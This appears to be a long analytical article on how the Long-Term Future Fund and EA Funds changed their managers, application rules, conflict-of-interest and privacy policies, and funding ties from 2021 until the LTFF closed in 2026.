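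The increase in applications had started under the old committee, which attributed it mostly to better outreach, especially through 80,000 Hours' job board and newsletter. Vollmer told donors in March that promotion had probably increased applications again, and that several of the new grants had come from approaching particular people. The new managers were not the main reason so many applications arrived, though they could decide which ones to accept.

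A commenter, jackmalde, asked Bergal why she had raised the possibility that standards had fallen. Bergal mentioned that the committee had new members and had moved its discussions from one shared spreadsheet to a separate document for each application, which made one manager feel less on top of the round. She saw no particular reason why either change would make the committee more lenient.

Bergal's assurance in March covered only the spring. Between August and December 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 54% of the applications that passed initial screening, about twice the spring rate. The applications may have improved, or the managers may have screened out more of them, but the increase is large enough that her assurance should not reassure anyone about the rest of the year.

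The commenter xccf, who thought small committees encouraged conformity, was more concerned about the people the LTFF turned away. Xccf argued that if the fund would not pay someone's hourly rate, it must value an hour of their work at less than that, so anyone who could earn the same rate elsewhere would do more good by taking a job and donating the money. Bergal answered that a rejection applied to a particular proposal, and that many applicants could do useful work on a different one. When xccf suggested helping applicants find that work, Bergal replied that this would take a lot of managers' time and often require mentoring, which the fund was badly placed to provide.

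The LTFF had also stopped offering feedback to everyone because it had received too many requests, and now gave it only when a manager was interested in giving it. This made xccf's worry about conformity more plausible, because rejected applicants who got no feedback could learn what the managers wanted mainly by studying earlier successful grants.

Bergal feared that weak work would put capable people off. She gave the example of cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which Luke Muehlhauser had described in a report on how new fields grow. Mainstream scientists are very sceptical of cryonics, and it has attracted little money. Bergal doubted that most weak LTFF grants could do that much damage, but expected them to have some effect on who joined the field. Xccf thought people would most likely just forget poor work.

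The grants give some support to both of them. Habryka approved a third grant of $30,000 for Alexander Turner's research on how to stop AI systems from causing unwanted side effects. In 2019 Habryka had thought this approach very unlikely to solve the central problems of alignment, but he had relied on researchers he trusted who were excited about it. Hubinger had mixed feelings about David Reber's project but supported it, largely because of the record of Michael Cohen, who would work with Reber. The managers knew almost nothing about Marc-Everin Carauleanu, and granted his request for $2,491 to write about the evolution of altruism partly because it was so small. The committee was willing to back ideas its members doubted, but was more cautious with people nobody in its network could vouch for.

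### What became of the grants

The Long-Term Future Fund does not appear to have published a systematic evaluation of the 2021 grants. In the fund's December 2020 question session, Gleave suggested looking back at grants on which the managers' scores had differed widely, to help show whether one manager's enthusiasm was a good enough reason to fund something. Bergal wanted to try quick forecasts for about half of the grants. Habryka was more doubtful, because a useful set of forecasts for his own organisation usually took him five to ten hours to write.

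The managers looked at results mainly when someone applied again. Before giving AI Safety Camp $85,000 in the spring, Habryka surveyed some former participants and talked to others who had since done promising work. Some reported very large benefits and none had noticed serious harm, but he still thought the camp offered too little mentoring. In July, Gleave renewed support for Joe Collman, who had found a new problem with debate, a proposal to supervise AI systems by having them argue against each other. Collman had produced little finished research, and Gleave warned that concrete results would count for more next time. These reviews leave out anyone who took one grant and never returned, including people who gave up on AI safety.

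The July report records what happened in a few cases. Reber stopped working with Cohen within months of receiving $3,273, and the LTFF gave James Bernardi $28,320 to take over the project. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, never took up a $10,000 grant for a competition to build better measures of happiness. Krueger was by then supervising Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a doctoral student with a clear interest in AI safety, as Gleave had hoped when he supported the lab. The LTFF gave Krasheninnikov a further $85,530 to help him do more research.

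## Which working rules changed, and how much of the 2021 arrangement remains?

EA Funds changed its rules for applicants in the same months as it changed its managers. In February, Vollmer (2021) reminded applicants in *Apply to EA Funds now* that the minimum grant had fallen from $10,000 to $1,000. The lower minimum allowed the LTFF to make some grants that spring, such as Marc-Everin Carauleanu's, that would previously have been too small.

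Applicants to the LTFF and the EAIF could now also ask for privacy. They could request a public report without their name, though the fund might refuse and make them choose between a public grant and none. Or they could request no report at all, in which case the fund would not pay for the project itself but would pass a good application to private donors.

On 5 March, two days before the deadline, EA Funds listed things it could pay for that might surprise people, including scholarships and teaching buy-outs, which pay a university to release a researcher from teaching. Few people had applied for scholarships, and both funds wanted more applications. Organisations could also apply if Open Philanthropy had not seriously considered them. People who needed money within a month did not have to wait for the next round, and Vollmer thought that even a project with three days to spare had a good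 chance if its case was strong enough. He advised people starting something new to ask for generous salaries over a short period, so that they could afford to give up early if it was not working.

EA Funds also offered to forward applications to Open Philanthropy, for-profit investors and other funders. A commenter worried that with so few large donors, one person's dislike could end an applicant's chances everywhere. Vollmer thought three to five large donors might be better than the existing one to three, but wanted them to coordinate. In late 2020 the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had wasted work by both approving the same three grants. He also wanted funders to compare notes on projects that might do harm. Such coordination could give applicants a second chance after a rejection, but it could also lead funders to share their doubts about an applicant.

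The managers had been volunteers but could now earn $40 an hour as contractors. A guest manager who worked the 50 hours Vollmer expected would have made about $2,000, which was unlikely to draw anyone away from another job.

### From rounds to rolling applications

The biggest change for applicants came on 17 June, when Vollmer (2021) announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* that the LTFF and the EAIF now accepted applications at any time instead of in rounds. The funds aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all within 42. Under the schedule published in February, someone who had just missed the 7 March deadline would normally have heard by 9 July, four months later, and someone who had just missed the October deadline would have waited five months. Josh Jacobson, a commenter who had received LTFF money, said he knew of people who had wanted to apply when no round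 was open and had moved on to work they considered less valuable.

Approved applicants typically waited three and a half weeks after the decision to be paid, because due diligence usually took a week and EA Funds paid grants in monthly batches. Urgent payments could go out in a few days.

James Smith, an academic, asked whether he could apply a year early, because traditional research funders would want his application well in advance. Vollmer said the funds would typically prefer to wait and see how a project developed, but he accepted long academic lead times as a good reason for an exception. Evan Hubinger, an LTFF manager, said he personally had no qualms about committing money 6 to 12 months ahead.

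The LTFF does not seem to have met its main target. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023, so fewer than half of applicants heard back within 21 days. The old schedule had allowed about the same time between a deadline and a decision, but applicants no longer had to wait for a deadline.

Anyone could now also suggest a person or an idea for the funds to support. Vollmer promised that the managers would read every suggestion but expected them to follow up on only a few, because "it's hard to find great grants". The commenter xccf replied that the managers could only know that it was hard to find grants they liked. Xccf thought they were too sceptical of independent researchers, and cited an analysis of a small sample in which such researchers had done better with LTFF money than organisations had. Oliver Habryka disagreed, saying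 he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers, but he thought working alone was a trap for some people.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

In March, Vollmer hoped to publish the conflict-of-interest policy within weeks, but EA Funds was short of staff, and he eventually posted an unfinished internal version in the comments under the announcement of the new managers. Habryka's earlier draft, *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, was meant to supplement CEA's general rules, which covered a narrower range of relationships.

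Under the version Vollmer posted, managers had to tell the fund's chair about any relationship that could seriously bias them, such as a romance, close friendship, close working relationship or shared home, but they did not have to say which kind it was. They would then normally stay out of the discussion and vote, and give up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write freely. They could still answer questions about the applicant, as an outside referee would.

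The policy allowed exceptions, and EA Funds gave an example from AI safety. Someone applies for a technical research grant and lives with the only person who knows that area of research. Other grantmakers who cover it are too busy or, in EA Funds' opinion, have poor judgement. EA Funds would normally try to refer the application to another good funder. If that was too difficult, the chair and the head of EA Funds would discuss the conflict, perhaps involve the trustees, and might then make the grant anyway. EA Funds preferred a conflicted evaluation to a much worse one or none at all.

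The exception is reasonable when the alternative is to reject work that nobody else can assess. But EA Funds itself decided whether the outside judges were good enough, and so whether the exception applied. Managers also did not have to disclose conflicts in payout reports. The LTFF had disclosed them in the spring, but it was free to stop.

### What donors could still see

In November, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (Bergal and Vollmer, 2021) went further than the February rules. The funds themselves would now consider making grants without any public report, and would turn to private donors or other large funders only if they were uncomfortable making the grant privately. Asking for privacy would very rarely affect the decision for individuals and new organisations, but it might slightly reduce an established organisation's chances.

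Bergal explained that several people had not applied for funding because they did not want a public report on their grant. They might worry about future employers, for example, or need money for mental health support. She thought the benefit of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency.

Devon Fritz, a commenter, proposed that EA Funds publish totals by type of grant, such as $100,000 a quarter for mental health support, without naming recipients. Fritz doubted that such support was a good way to improve the long-term future, and would be less willing to donate if the LTFF paid for it. Bergal liked the proposal but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of being included in even broad categories. Fritz had identified a real problem with the new rule, since donors could not decide whether to fund a type of grant they could not see.

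EA Funds was slow to report even the grants it intended to publish. On 13 December 2021, the commenter vipulnaik pointed out that the LTFF's latest report was from April. Another commenter noticed that the fund's displayed balance, about $2.5 million, matched total donations since then, although the fund had awarded nearly $1 million in July alone. Vollmer replied that EA Funds had made dozens of grants since the last reports, far more than in the same period of 2020. The website deducted grants from the balance only after the fund had reported them, and the fund pages still described the old schedule of three rounds a year. He corrected the schedule, agreed that the balance was confusing and planned to make it less prominent.

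Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues wrote that the EAIF's report for May to August, published on 24 December, was less detailed than the previous one. The fund had made 42 grants worth $1.7 million and accepted 71% of the applications that passed its initial screening, up from 45% in the spring. The managers acknowledged that this seemed high but were tentatively satisfied after a quick review. Vollmer made a spot check and thought that very few of the grants might fall below the standard. Donors therefore saw less of the managers' reasoning when the higher acceptance rate gave them more reason to want it.

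Later, EA Funds put its public grants into a searchable database. *EA Funds has a public grants database* explained that the old reports had been excellent but took too much of the managers' time. The database lists each grant's recipient, amount and project summary, which makes it easy to see where the money went, but it cannot replace a manager's explanation of why a grant deserved funding.

By April 2022 Vollmer no longer ran EA Funds. Caleb Parikh, the new interim head, told a worried donor that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders so that ordinary donors would not pay for projects they could not see. He added that the funds were mostly for people willing to rely on the managers' judgement. Robert Jones, another commenter, objected that Giving What We Can was recommending the funds to "most people", who could not know whether to trust the managers.

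Parikh's assurance is hard to reconcile with the LTFF's next report, in which Bergal and Zhang's team counted 52 grantees who had asked for no public report and mentioned only two referrals to other funders. Private donors may have paid for grants that the LTFF listed as its own. Either way, the 52 grantees received $1.41 million, about 11% of the $13.0 million the fund recommended in those sixteen months, so most of the money was still publicly reported. In the following report, *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues counted 13 grantees without a public report, who received $529,819, and another 25 whose reports were anonymous.

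### Who stayed

Hubinger moved from guest to regular LTFF manager by June 2021. Daniel Eth, another of the three guests that spring, co-wrote the March 2024 report. The trial of guest managers therefore helped the LTFF find people who served longer. Both funds continued the trial through the summer of 2021, when Linh Chi Nguyen became a guest at the EAIF. It is less clear how long it lasted after that. The March 2024 report lists none of its nine authors as a guest.

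Vollmer later helped set up the Atlas Fellowship, which he describes as a talent search and scholarship program for exceptional students. Parikh, who succeeded him at EA Funds, was also chairing the LTFF by March 2024.

The two-year terms were due to end in March 2023, when EA Funds had said it would run another selection process. Bergal was still chair that August, as was Max Daniel at the EAIF. EA Funds said both were leaving because of their jobs at Open Philanthropy, and did not mention terms or reappointment. Habryka remained an LTFF manager until 2026. The terms seem to have had little effect on who served.

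### Separation from Open Philanthropy

The ties between EA Funds and Open Philanthropy had grown since Bergal's appointment. Daniel joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022, and after that its employees chaired both funds. Claire Zabel, who had helped select the managers in 2021, supervised Bergal and Daniel there. She also sat on the board of EA Funds' legal host in Britain and regularly advised the head of EA Funds.

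According to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), Open Philanthropy had also paid all of EA Funds' running costs over the previous year and a substantial part of the two funds' grant budgets, although most of the LTFF's money came from elsewhere. Some managers thought they should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's views than either the head of EA Funds or the Open Philanthropy employee assessing EA Funds considered necessary. Open Philanthropy could therefore influence managers without demanding anything. This influence is the best evidence that the dual roles had a downside.

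EA Funds and Open Philanthropy wanted more distance from each other after the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of the movement, left projects more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Daniel was to step down on 2 August 2023 and Bergal in October. Zabel would no longer be the board's contact for EA Funds. For six months, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund, instead of making a fixed grant. Zabel warned donors not to read the matching as a strong endorsement.

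The LTFF was confident that it could spend $1 million a month well, but expected monthly donations of only $120,000, or $360,000 with Open Philanthropy's match. EA Funds calculated that another $1.27 million in donations over six months would close the gap, but it did not account for the match's $3.5 million cap. With the cap, the LTFF would have needed about $1.78 million instead. Independence therefore meant spending more time on fundraising, and probably rejecting applications that the managers wanted to fund.

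### The return to CEA and the end of the LTFF

EA Funds paused its grantmaking in June and July 2025 and rejoined CEA around the same time. In *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA presented the merger as a step towards diversifying the movement's funding. Loïc Watine, who came from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, became director of EA Funds in January 2026.

In the spring, Watine (2026) wrote in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that each fund needed a full-time leader. Under a full-time leader, the Animal Welfare Fund had gone from raising about $3 million a year to $10 million in little more than a year. He admitted that elsewhere, some applicants had waited too long for decisions and EA Funds had put too little work into fundraising and communication. He was looking for new heads for the EAIF and for EA Funds' work on global catastrophic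 risks. EA Funds still had the four funds it had in 2021 and had not added the more easily understood longtermist fund that Vollmer had considered.

On 11 August 2026, the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing it. Parikh (2026) explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the LTFF had once been one of the few funders making certain kinds of AI safety grants, but that many others now made them. The managers also had other work they thought would do more good.

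Parikh also complained about CEA's caution over unusual grants, which he thought reasonable but did not want to work under. Such grants, for example to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, created legal and reputational risks for CEA, so he had begun to limit what he considered. In March 2021 EA Funds had told applicants that it had few constraints and was "good at finding workarounds".

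Parikh also disagreed with Watine about full-time grantmakers. He thought they had too little contact with research and organisation-building to form strong views of their own, which was why the LTFF had relied on people who did such work and made grants part-time. The LTFF's late reports and missed response target support Watine's case for full-time staff, but neither these problems nor the Animal Welfare Fund's success at raising money shows that full-time staff would choose better grants.

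Since 2017 the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. It paid out over a third of that money in the sixteen months to April 2023, when it made 327 grants worth $12.16 million, or about $9 million a year. The fund's official scope stayed broadly longtermist to the end, but Parikh wrote that in its last few years it had become mostly focused on AI risk.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers decided to give three quarters of it to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had launched in July. Funders there choose which evaluators to follow and share the cost of projects that several want to support. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) set a 3% fee for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. Lightcone waived both on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied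 that a bigger problem than fees was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round. Some LTFF managers also planned to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a separate fund started in December 2023.

The remaining quarter went to EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund. Parikh advises it but did not want it to take the LTFF's name, because he thought the LTFF's record belonged to the people who had made its grants. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time. It supports work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI.

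The Transformative AI Fund keeps several of the 2021 rules. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, wrote that anyone, including individuals, can apply at any time and that grants will usually stay below $150,000. Recipients can still keep their names out of the public database when their work requires it, but the fund will include their grants in its published totals, much as Fritz had proposed in 2021. Unlike Vollmer, Lundin has not promised a response time, because he does not want to give figures before the fund can meet them. He expected to publish the first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

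In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can decided that donors could not use its earlier evaluation of the LTFF to judge whether to trust the new team. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once there are grants to assess.
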